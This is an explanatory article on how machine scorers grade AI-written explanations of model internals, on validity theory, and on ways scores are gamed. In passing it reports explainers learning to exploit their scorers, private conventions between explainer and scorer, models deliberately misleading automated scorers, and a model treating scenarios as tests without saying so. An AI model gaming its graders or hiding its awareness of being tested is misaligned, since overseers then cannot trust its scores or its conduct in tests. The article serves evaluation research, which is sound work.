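# Validity and gaming of machine scoring for machine-written explanations

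## How one machine scores another machine's explanation

Automated interpretability is the use of AI systems to explain, in ordinary language, how other AI systems work inside or why they behave as they do. Training a language model produces billions of numbers that few people can interpret. Researchers have long tried to work out by hand what these numbers do, and in recent years they have used language models to write many of the descriptions. In the largest early effort, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), GPT-4 wrote and scored an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2. For most of these explanations, the score is the only evidence that they are true, and a false explanation can sometimes score high.

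The target model is the AI model under study, the explainer writes the explanation, and the scorer grades it. The explainer and scorer are often general-purpose language models, and one model can fill both roles, as GPT-4 did for OpenAI.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers for each token. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that part of the model produces while processing a text. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and it produces one number per token. Researchers say that a neuron is active, or that it fires, when its activation is high.

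Neurons turn out to be awkward things to describe. Most of them fire in several unrelated kinds of context, as Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, point out, so no short sentence fits. Much recent work therefore describes features instead. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, which amounts to a particular weighted mixture of many neurons. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE: a small network that engineers train to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features out of many. In symbols, the SAE approximates the activation x as

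x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + … + b

where each v is the direction of one feature, each f is the strength of that feature on the current token, and b is a constant. Nearly all the f's are zero. In the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues studied, some of which hold 131,000 features, fewer than 60 are active at once. The hope is that each feature, unlike most neurons, fires for one describable reason.

### One feature, from text to score

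In 2024, EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, introduced its scoring software with the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The example is based on a real neuron, which fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". According to the credits of the technical paper by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), Leo Gao found that neuron during the OpenAI project and was the first there to notice that the machine-written explanations were too broad.

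At first nobody knows what the feature responds to. Researchers run the target model over a large body of text and record the feature's activation at every token. A given feature is inactive on almost all tokens, so software collects the passages where it activates, marks the active tokens and records the strength of each activation. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of text and gave their explainer forty such passages, each 32 tokens long. For the "stop" feature, these might include "please don't *stop* on my account" and "the rain won't *stop* before Sunday", where italics represent the marks. The explainer uses only this evidence to write a phrase, perhaps "the word 'stop' after a negative contraction".

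The scorer then receives the phrase and passages that the explainer did not see, but no activations. In the original form of the test, called simulation, it uses the explanation to predict how strongly the feature fires on each token. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the recorded activations, which measures how closely they rise and fall together on a scale from −1 to 1. A scorer whose predictions match the activations perfectly gets 1, and one that guesses gets about 0. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly, but that more than 1,000 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8.

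Testing a scorer with the wrong explanation shows what chance level looks like in practice. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) had a scorer predict the activations of 49 features, first from each feature's own explanation and then from a shuffled one, taken from a different feature. The average correlation was 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with the shuffled ones.

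Simulation is slow because the scorer must produce a number for every token. Two faster tests require only a yes or no for each passage. In detection, the scorer judges whether the feature fires anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether they match the explanation. A typical fuzzing run on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores explanations and their scores, uses twenty passages on which the feature fires and five on which it does not, each 17 tokens long. Because these numbers are uneven, a scorer could do well by always answering yes. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on the two kinds of passage, so guessing earns 0.5.

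An explanation can be too broad or too narrow. Suppose a feature fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and a test contains forty passages with "stop", of which ten have it after "don't", ten after "won't" and twenty elsewhere, as in "the bus stop". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It picks out all forty passages, so it finds every passage on which the feature fires and has full recall. Its precision is only 50 per cent, because half of the passages it picks are wrong. The explanation "the word 'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. It picks ten passages and is right about each, so its precision is 100 per cent, but its recall is 50 per cent because it misses the ten passages with "won't stop".

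A real test rarely contains those twenty other passages. Simulation tests usually mix the passages on which the unit fires most strongly with passages drawn at random. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAI's version as using five of each. If one random passage in a thousand contains a "stop" without "don't" or "won't", the chance that any of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about one in two hundred, so the test will almost never show that the broad explanation is wrong. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" and an explanation that reads "year 2000 and 2001". Half of that explanation is false, but it will very probably get a perfect score. The narrow explanation is much more likely to lose points, because "won't stop" is likely to turn up among the strongest passages, where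 predicting silence lowers the score.

The choice of passages also affects what the explainer writes. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer given only the strongest examples tends to describe those well and miss the rest of the feature's range. If all forty passages read "don't stop", the explainer would have no evidence that the feature also responds to "won't". Sampling evenly across weak and strong activations can instead produce a description too general to be informative.

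### What machines explain, and the four ways of scoring it

The "stop" sentence explains a unit, which can be a neuron or a feature. Such an explanation is a general claim. Huang and colleagues take it to mean that the neuron fires on every text that fits the description and on no others.

Other explanations describe what a single activation contains at one token of one text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system at the AI company Anthropic that takes in an activation, which is a list of numbers, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. They gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, the rhyme the model went on to use.

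An explanation can also be about a model's behaviour, in which case the explainer is often the target model itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that assesses two patients for heart disease. The patients differ only in age, but the model gives them different answers, so age must have mattered. An explanation that cites chest pain and leaves out age may be plausible, meaning that a reader would believe it. But it is not faithful, because a faithful explanation is accurate about the process or causes that produced the answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) warns that models' accounts of their own decisions are often plausible but may have no connection to the computation behind them.

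Researchers score these explanations in four main ways:

1. Predicting activations: the scorer forecasts from the explanation where, or how strongly, a unit fires, and software compares the forecast with the recorded activations.
2. Rebuilding the activation: a second model turns the explanation back into a list of numbers, and the score measures how close that list comes to the original.
3. Predicting behaviour: the scorer forecasts what the target model will do on changed inputs, and the explanation earns credit for helping, a quality that *Would this change your answer?* (2026) and other work call counterfactual simulatability.
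4. Grading by reading: a language model in the role of judge reads the explanation and marks it, often against a description that people or an earlier method supplied.

Researchers can combine these methods. Li and colleagues, for example, scored descriptions of features both by simulation and with a judge that rated each description's similarity to an existing one from 0 to 1.

### Why machines do the scoring, and what the scores are for

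The first reason is volume. A person who spent one minute on each of the 307,200 GPT-2 neurons in OpenAI's study would need about two and a half years of full-time work, and GPT-2 was by then an old, small model. A year later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*). At the same pace, those features would take one person about 130 years. The number of possible explanations of single internal states has no natural limit, since every token of every text yields a new activation to explain.

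Many researchers would still prefer human judgement. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) looked for an automated test because manual evaluation cannot keep up with automated explaining. Lower costs also favour automated scoring. EleutherAI estimated that explaining and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods. At that price, a laboratory can score every explanation it produces and discard those with low scores.

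Researchers also use scores to compare tools. A team that invents a new kind of SAE needs to show that its features make more sense than those of older kinds. Teams often do this by having a language model explain both sets of features, then reporting which explanations score higher. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) describes these scores as the main way to judge whether SAE features are interpretable.

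Researchers increasingly use scores to train explainers too. Li and colleagues searched for the explanation with the highest simulation score and trained their explainer to produce it. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write sample texts from each candidate explanation, measured how strongly those texts activated the feature, and trained the explainer to prefer the highest-scoring candidates. The Anthropic system learned similarly, with a reward for how closely the rebuilt activation matched the original. This training makes an explainer better at whatever the score measures, so if the score rewards inaccurate explanations, the explainer learns to produce them.

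Safety is the use with the most at stake. In 2023, OpenAI's long-term aim was to find safety problems in its largest models by interpreting them, both before and after release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have since used their explanations in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The explanations pointed to cases in which the model treated a scenario as a test without saying so, which affects how far anyone can trust its good conduct in tests. The team checked its findings by independent methods, but an auditor who reads such an explanation still relies indirectly on the score that shaped it.

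### What the scorer has no access to

According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), "we can't directly check whether an explanation is accurate" because nobody knows what an activation encodes. Researchers instead ask a question that a machine can answer, and the information the machine lacks differs from method to method.

A neuron's or feature's activations can be recorded exactly, but only for the texts that someone runs through the model. The explanation is meant to cover all texts, and there is no known correct explanation to compare it with. OpenAI cautioned that even a high-scoring explanation might fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, since it only describes a correlation. Some units are also easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the texts that activate them. EleutherAI found a feature that activates on a jumble of function words and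 punctuation and makes pronouns such as "her" and "she" more likely as the next word. A scorer that tests only which texts activate the feature cannot reward the explanation "promotes gendered pronouns", even though it is correct.

For a single internal state, the original numbers are available, but there is no record of what they mean. Some claims in an explanation can be checked against the source passage. For example, one of Anthropic's explanations quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a passage that did not contain it. Claims about what the model was planning or suspecting cannot be checked this way. Explanations of behaviour have a similar problem, because the target model's answers are recorded but its reasons are not.

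A judge model usually has less evidence to use than other kinds of scorer. When it compares an explanation with an expert's description, the grade depends on that description being correct, and Haklay and colleagues found published descriptions that did not fit the components they described. When there is no expert description, the judge has only the explanation's wording and its own estimate of how plausible the explanation is.

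## What makes a score valid

Psychologists have long had to score things that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. A tester has to infer a person's anxiety from something measurable and then defend the inference. The meaning of an activation also has to be inferred, because no record of it exists. Validity theory covers how to make and defend such inferences. It was developed for tests of people, but most of it also applies to machine scores for explanations.

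### Constructs

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, gave validity theory its central term, "construct", meaning an attribute that the tester supposes people to have and expects to show in their test performance. Cheerfulness is a construct, and the accuracy of an explanation can be treated as one too. Some tests need no construct. An employer who uses a block-handling test only to predict job performance can check the scores against that performance, which then serves as the criterion, an independent result used to check a score. Construct validation is needed when no available criterion fully defines the quality of interest.

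Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. A claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs further evidence, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. The tester therefore works out what else each interpretation predicts. If the test measures anxiety, high scorers should also seem tense to people who live with them (the correlation in the example is 0.45) and score high on an established anxiety scale (0.68). If it measures ambition, scores should correlate with students' career aims, but in the example they do not. Cronbach and Meehl call the expected relations around a construct its nomological network. Some of these relations must involve things that anyone can observe.

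A simulation score of 0.8 for the explanation "the word 'stop' after a negative contraction" is a correlation. Interpreting it as evidence that the explanation is accurate implies predictions that researchers can test. The score should drop if a researcher changes "stop" to "start" in the explanation, and new sentences written to fit the explanation should activate the feature. Padding the explanation with empty words should not change the score. Some AI safety researchers already apply such standards to their own field. Under the rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a study earns the top grade for construct validity only if, among other things, it separates its target from neighbouring constructs and deals with rival explanations such as memorization.

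### Two threats

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) restates Messick's 1989 theory that validity belongs to the meaning people give a score, not to the test itself. If a phrase explaining a feature scores 0.8, for example, that score may be good evidence that the phrase picks out the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, but poor evidence that the phrase covers everything the feature does.

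Messick names two threats to validity and thinks every assessment suffers from both to some extent. One is construct under-representation, which means that the test leaves out important parts of the construct. A simulation test that almost never includes "the bus stop" has this fault, because it barely tests the explanation's precision. So does any test that covers only the texts that activate a feature and not the feature's effect on the model's output.

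Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct being measured, and it can make scores too low or too high. A history test written in difficult prose gives poor readers lower marks than their knowledge of history deserves. Similarly, a scorer with little knowledge of chemistry may fail to apply "fires on the names of ketones" and mark down an accurate explanation. Scores are too high when the format gives away the answer or the material is already familiar. For example, any competent scorer can guess that a chatbot will refuse to help build a bomb, so a score that merely counts correct guesses makes every explanation attached to that case look good. Cronbach and Meehl describe an older example, in which psychologists measured empathy by having a judge observe someone briefly and predict that person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical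 analysis showed that the scores depended partly on how the judge perceived people in general, so they could not serve as evidence of insight into a particular person.

Researchers can sometimes estimate limits on how much of a score's variance is irrelevant to what it is meant to measure. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. If a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity, then at least 16 per cent of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for creativity, at least 36 per cent is tentatively relevant, and the true relevant share is between 36 and 84 per cent. Cronbach and Meehl preferred such a range to a verdict that a test "is valid". A researcher could make the same calculation for an explanation's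 score and its length, provided that longer explanations are no more accurate than shorter ones.

What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American teaching standards describe. Similarly, clear writing should raise an explanation's score if the score is meant to measure how much the explanation helps a reader, but not if it is meant to measure accuracy.

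### Why agreement is not enough

A reliable score stays much the same when arbitrary details of the measurement change, such as which passages a researcher happens to draw. Van der Ben and colleagues, who study the reliability of feature scores, treat reliability as a precondition for any claim of validity. Reliability is not sufficient, however, because a scorer that only counted words would be perfectly reliable without being valid.

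Agreement with human raters looks like stronger evidence, since people and machines are different kinds of judge. But they can share a bias. Suppose that people and a machine each mark four explanations out of ten:

| Explanation | Accurate? | People's mark | Machine's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | No | 3 | 4 |
| Short | Yes | 5 | 4 |
| Long | No | 7 | 8 |
| Long | Yes | 9 | 8 |

The two sets of marks are never more than one point apart. Both average 6, so people's marks deviate from the mean by −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the machine's by −2, −2, 2 and 2. The correlation is therefore

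r = (6 + 2 + 2 + 6) / √(20 × 16) ≈ 0.89

The correlation between the machine's marks and accuracy is exactly zero, because the machine gives 4 to every short explanation and 8 to every long one. Accuracy has only a small effect on the human marks. Its correlation with them is 0.45, so it accounts for 20 per cent of their variance, and length accounts for the other 80. Most developers would be pleased with the agreement between the human and machine marks, and collecting more human marks of this kind would only confirm it. Comparing explanations of equal length would reveal the fault.

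In essay scoring, the scorer that agrees most with human markers may not be the one that best follows the marking rubric. Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, found that large language models agreed less with human markers than older neural scorers did but followed the rubric better. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, accordingly report a scorer's agreement with people separately from the essay features associated with its scores.

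### Four constructs under one name

An explanation score may be meant to measure accuracy, faithfulness, plausibility or usefulness. An accurate explanation makes true claims about the thing it explains, and a faithful one is accurate about causes. A plausible explanation need only be believable, while a useful one helps someone with a task, such as predicting the model's next answer or catching its mistakes. The four qualities often occur together, so one score can seem to measure them all, but for any two of them, an explanation can have one without the other.

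An explanation can be accurate but unfaithful when it cites information that the model represents but does not use. *NeuroFaith* (2025) gives explanations two scores, one for whether the concepts they mention can be read off the model's internal states and one for whether those concepts influence its answer. For example, a model that assesses a patient for heart disease might represent the patient's age without using it to reach an answer. It would be accurate to say that the model represents the patient's age, but an explanation that it answered as it did because of the patient's age would be unfaithful.

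Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) is the standard treatment of faithfulness and plausibility. It describes a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. Training an explainer on explanations that people wrote encourages such explanations, since it rewards the explainer for saying what a person would say. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be used to test faithfulness, because anyone able to judge would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject human labels of the correct answer, because an explanation has to account for the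 model's errors too.

An accurate explanation can be hard to believe. EleutherAI's pronoun feature activates on function words and punctuation, and a reader who looked only at those would probably reject the correct explanation, "promotes gendered pronouns".

Accuracy is also different from usefulness. The explanation "year 2000 and 2001" is half false but still a good guide to when its neuron fires on ordinary text. "This feature fires on some tokens and not on others" is useless because it is true of practically every feature.

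An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights the words that supposedly mattered to a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the silly ones, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model reached its answers. The highlighted punctuation also shows that an explanation can be useful without being plausible. An explanation can also be plausible but useless. Most readers would accept "the model weighed all the symptoms", but none could use it to predict anything. A faithful explanation may be useless because of its size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that a circuit, the set of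 connected parts that carries out a computation, can be too large for anyone to understand.

A score may not measure the quality it is named for. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) measures faithfulness partly by having a model write five questions based on an explanation and then checking whether the explanation contains enough information to answer them. A completely made-up explanation could pass this check because the questions are based on the explanation itself.

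Even researchers who agree on the construct may test different claims. Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone with a low income or a recent default. An applicant has both, and the explanation for the refusal names the default. The model still refuses if the default is deleted from the application, so the explanation fails a test of whether the decision depended on it. But the model also refuses when everything except the default is deleted, so the explanation passes a test of whether the default was enough. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that published measures of these two kinds can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that neither measure is necessarily wrong. An explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is correct, but a bare list of reasons doesn't specify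 the claim, so it has to be determined by how the explanation will be used. American credit law requires lenders to give notice of the "principal reasons" for a refusal, and Shanklin and colleagues find that the notice's rules and purposes settle some of these choices but leave others open.

### From "this text scored 0.8" to "we may rely on it"

Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, turned these concerns into a procedure, most fully in a 2013 paper. The tester writes out the argument that leads from the score to its intended use, with an assumption at every step, and then looks for evidence for and against each assumption. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, who apply the approach to machine-learning benchmarks, put its logic in one line:

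M ∧ A → I

A measurement supports an inference only in combination with certain assumptions. Other theorists hold that validity is a fact about the instrument, such as whether the construct causes the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two views as compatible, since the second concerns what validity is and the first concerns how anyone could know about it.

Kane's chain has four links: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) describes how researchers added others when they applied the chain to the TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students. One addition, confusingly called the explanation inference, is essential here because it attributes the performance to the construct and not to something else. For the "stop" feature, the chain would run as follows.

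1. Scoring. "The explanation scored 0.8" becomes "the scorer's predictions matched the feature's activations this well". The evidence is procedural: correct recordings, a correct calculation, and test passages that the explainer had not seen.
2. Generalization. "It scored 0.8 on these passages" becomes "it would score about 0.8 on others like them". This needs enough passages, drawn independently from the same body of text, and repeat runs in which the score holds steady. A different scorer or a paraphrase of the explanation should not change it much either.
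3. Explanation. "It reliably scores about 0.8" becomes "it does so because it is accurate". Here the researcher has to rule out rivals, for example by checking that a shuffled or deliberately falsified explanation scores much lower. The test also needs passages such as "the bus stop", on which an accurate explanation and a merely similar one make different predictions.
4. Extrapolation. "It is accurate on this kind of text" becomes "it is accurate wherever we intend to use it". That calls for tests on the texts in question, which might be computer code, other languages or conversations with users.
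5. Decision. "It is accurate there" becomes "we may rely on this account of the model". The evidence depends on the decision. An engineer who wants to switch the feature off to change the model's behaviour needs to know what the feature causes, and so needs experiments that alter it. An auditor who accepts every explanation above 0.8 needs to know how many of those are wrong and what a mistake would cost.

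Strong evidence for one step cannot make up for missing evidence at an earlier one. Modest doubts about each step also compound. If each of the five steps independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding, the whole argument has a 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, chance of holding.

When a link lacks support, the remedy is to claim less. Freiesleben and Zezulka make this the last step of their procedure, and the researcher then runs the validation again for the narrower inference. Someone with good evidence for only the first two links of the "stop" argument could still report that the phrase reliably predicts the feature's activations on a certain mix of web text. That may be enough for choosing which features a person should look at first.

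Cizek criticizes the link between validity and decisions in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, arguing that the word "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for what people do with it. The objection has some force here, because a score might measure accuracy well and still be a bad basis for releasing a model if even a few false explanations would be too many. The auditor needs evidence on both the score's meaning and its use, whether one calls such a case a failure of validity or an unwise use.

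### When nobody can check the truth

All of this assumes that a score could measure accuracy, which a sceptic may doubt. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that nobody can obtain an answer key for a model's reasoning, and there is none for activations either. There may not even be a correct answer, since a list of several thousand numbers might not mean anything a sentence could express. On this view, a reconstruction score measures only reconstruction and a simulation score measures only prediction, so calling either a measure of accuracy adds nothing.

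Psychologists had the same dispute. Cronbach and Meehl quote Anne Anastasi, who wrote that to claim a test measures anything beyond its criterion is "pure speculation". They answer with the history of temperature, in which nobody ever had a true temperature to compare readings against. People first judged heat by touch, and they came to trust a column of mercury partly because it roughly agreed with touch. Mercury then proved more consistent than touch, since samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Eventually a theory of moving particles explained why mercury expands, and the human sense of heat, once the criterion, became minor and fallible evidence.

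Explanations allow partial tests of this kind. One example is the claim that a model, at the end of a line of verse, is already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". If so, the model should usually go on to write "rabbit", and a researcher who alters the relevant part of the activation should be able to change the rhyme. Repeated failures would count heavily against the claim. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) bases its definition of faithfulness on this idea, but applies it to scores that attribute an output to its sources, not to prose explanations. To be faithful, the scores must predict the effects of a stated family of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and the interventions must not create conditions that were absent from the model's training.

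Such tests yield degrees of accuracy, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should want this. An explanation is an approximation, so anyone who looks hard enough will find inputs it gets wrong. They propose that researchers instead establish for which models, tasks or kinds of input a method is faithful enough to be useful.

Cronbach and Meehl themselves set a limit on this reply. A construct with no observable consequences cannot be validated, and one with few has only a loose meaning. "The model is planning a rhyme" has observable consequences, but "The model has a faint sense of unease about the passage" may have none that its author could name. If so, the sceptic is right about that claim, and no score, however high, is evidence that it is accurate. An explanation a few paragraphs long can contain both kinds of claim, and a single score for the whole text does not show which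 ones the evidence supports.

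## What counts as gaming a score

A high score is supposed to be evidence that an explanation is accurate. Gaming the score means getting a high score through something that would have earned it even if the explanation were inaccurate.

The definition suggests an experiment in which a researcher makes the explanation false, keeps whatever else might have raised its score, and has it scored again. Suppose a judge gives 8 out of 10 to "the word 'stop' after a negative contraction". The researcher changes "stop" to "start" and keeps the length, format and tone the same. If the score falls to 2, the original 8 depended on the claim being true. If it stays at 8, the score came from something else about the text and is no evidence about the feature. Many results would fall in between. If the score drops to 6, and an explanation with nothing in its favour gets 2, then accuracy accounts for two of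 the six points above that floor and something else accounts for the other four.

*RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for spotting AI systems that exploit their scorers, gives the example of a program that scores recommendation letters partly by counting positive words. The writer adds superlatives instead of evidence. The superlatives would earn the same marks for a worse candidate, much as nonsense essays have earned high marks from essay-scoring software.

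*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) uses a similar counterfactual for people who adapt to an automated decision. In one example, a company's hiring software favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects, so an applicant contributes more. If the work makes her a better engineer, she has improved. If good engineers merely tend to do such work, her rating rises but her skill does not, and she has gamed the software. The software receives the same data either way, so telling the two cases apart requires knowing what causes what. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rating that encourages improvement is as hard as discovering those causes. They also show that a rating based on a symptom of skill can still produce improvement if raising the skill and the symptom together is easier than raising the symptom alone. A judge that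 rewards length might likewise improve an explainer whose easiest way to write more is to study more passages.

### Error, noise and deceit

An explanation can be wrong and still score well without gaming the score. For example, the explanation "year 2000 and 2001" is half false but scores high. If a researcher changes "2000" to "1950", the score collapses, which shows that it came from the true half. The flaw is in the test, which never checked the false half.

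Random noise is different again. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's mark as a sum:

mark = true quality + bias + noise

Noise is the part of a score that changes when the same explanation is scored again, and it averages out over enough scorings. Bias is a consistent tendency to reward something other than quality, such as wordiness, and repeated scoring does not remove it. Getting one lucky score is not gaming. It is harder to say whether keeping the luckiest of a hundred scores is, but calculating how much that selection raises the score helps to decide.

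Gaming a score, unlike deceit, does not require an intention to create a false belief. A scorer that counts words will overrate a long explanation whatever its author intended. Miller and colleagues note that "gaming" often carries a moral judgement, usually from the standpoint of whoever runs the system. Here the word describes only how an explanation got its marks.

### Hard cases

If a teacher knows that an exam covers fractions and drills fractions all term, the pupils have not gamed the exam, because they learn fractions and their marks would fall without that knowledge. But their marks are now poor evidence about the rest of their mathematics. If the teacher instead shows them that the longest answer is usually the right one, they are gaming the exam, because their marks no longer depend on knowing any mathematics. An explainer that learns to describe only a feature's strongest activations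 resembles the pupils who drilled fractions, because its score supports little beyond a claim about strong activations.

An explanation can also be true by luck. Suppose an explainer ignores the passages, guesses "the word 'stop' after a negative contraction", and happens to be right. This is not gaming, since the explanation scores well because it is true and a false version would not. The score is good evidence about that explanation but poor evidence about the explainer's next one. Conversely, an accurate explanation can score well for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, for example when a judge gives 8 to every long explanation.

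The original experiment does not work on the vague explanation "this feature fires on some tokens and not on others", because it is true of almost any feature. A researcher can instead keep the explanation and change the feature. The explanation fits every other feature equally well, so its score cannot come from accuracy about this one. It should score about 0 in simulation, but it could score 80 per cent in a typical fuzzing run if it led the scorer to answer yes every time and the researcher did not report balanced accuracy. "Words to do with stopping" is somewhere between vague and precise, and the number of other features on which it scores equally well roughly measures how vague it is.

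### Routes to an unearned score

An explanation can come by marks that it did not earn in at least five ways:

1. Clues in the test items. The scorer can answer the questions without the explanation, which then gets credit for the answers.
2. Selection. Someone scores many explanations and keeps the highest scorers, which are partly the luckiest.
3. Training. The explainer learns to produce whatever raised its score before, including text that exploits the scorer's weak points.
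4. A private convention. When the explainer and the scorer learn together, words can come to carry information that they do not carry for a human reader.
5. Intent. Researchers have shown that language models can mislead automated scorers on purpose.

Clues raise scores even when nobody is trying to. The other routes involve pressure to raise the score, and the usual reference for these is Goodhart's law.

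### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that this covers.

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest form. If a measure equals the goal plus noise, the cases with the highest measurements will tend to have a lot of both. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team by height alone, where height helps but the tallest candidates will rarely be the best players. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the effect is only irreducible error and misses the point of Goodhart's law, which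 is about things going unexpectedly wrong. The objection is fair about the name. But the luck in a winning score would have raised an inaccurate explanation's score just as much, so by the counterfactual test, anyone who reports the winning score as an ordinary measurement is reporting a partly gamed one.

In extremal Goodhart, optimizing for a measure pushes cases into a range where the measure no longer tracks the goal. For example, a scorer trained on ordinary explanations may learn to associate detail with accuracy, then keep rewarding detail in explanations far longer than any in its training data.

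Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure, or something connected to it, without affecting the goal. For example, a teacher who alters grades doesn't increase what the pupils know. Similarly, explanations that quote exact words from the passages may tend to be accurate because their author read closely. Telling authors to quote exact words would then raise the scores of careless explanations too.

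Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals. In the story behind the "cobra effect", the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. The party seeking the reward finds a factor that affects the measure but that nobody thought to control, because it had never varied before. A private convention between explainer and scorer fits this description. Before joint training, the explainer's choice between two synonyms gives the scorer no information about the activation, but afterwards it may. The explainer doesn't need goals in the human sense, because the reward creates the pressure to raise the score.

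### The best of a hundred

Selection is the easiest route to calculate. Suppose a laboratory writes 100 explanations of a feature and keeps the one with the highest score, where

score = accuracy + error

Accuracy and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score therefore has variance 2 and standard deviation √2 ≈ 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5.

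Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of such a score is real. The expected share is

variance of accuracy / (variance of accuracy + variance of error)

which here is one half. Of the winner's 3.5 points, about 1.8 are accuracy and the rest is error that happened to be favourable. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the same split in a more general model. The table applies it to different numbers of candidates.

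| Candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's average accuracy | Average accuracy of the truly best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

Selection is still worthwhile here, because the top-scoring explanation out of 100 is much more accurate than an average one, and adding candidates improves its accuracy further. But its score overstates its accuracy, by a margin that grows with the number of candidates.

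The overstatement is large enough to matter. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly re-drew the tasks of a public software-engineering benchmark and ranked 173 models each time. They estimate that luck accounts for 0.9 percentage points of the leading score of 79.2 per cent. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than that. The benchmark has 500 tasks, and the overstatement is larger on smaller tests. Hu and Tang studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better. When the models compared versions on 16 test items, the final score exceeded accuracy on unused items by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Simulation tests of a neuron may use only ten passages, although each passage gives more information than one right-or-wrong answer because it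 yields a prediction for every token. Li and colleagues trained their explainer on top-scoring explanations, so any luck in those scores probably affected which explanations it learned from.

Scoring the winner again on fresh passages removes the part of the error that came from which passages were sampled, but it does not remove bias. If the winner scored well because the scorer gives long explanations higher scores, it will score well again.

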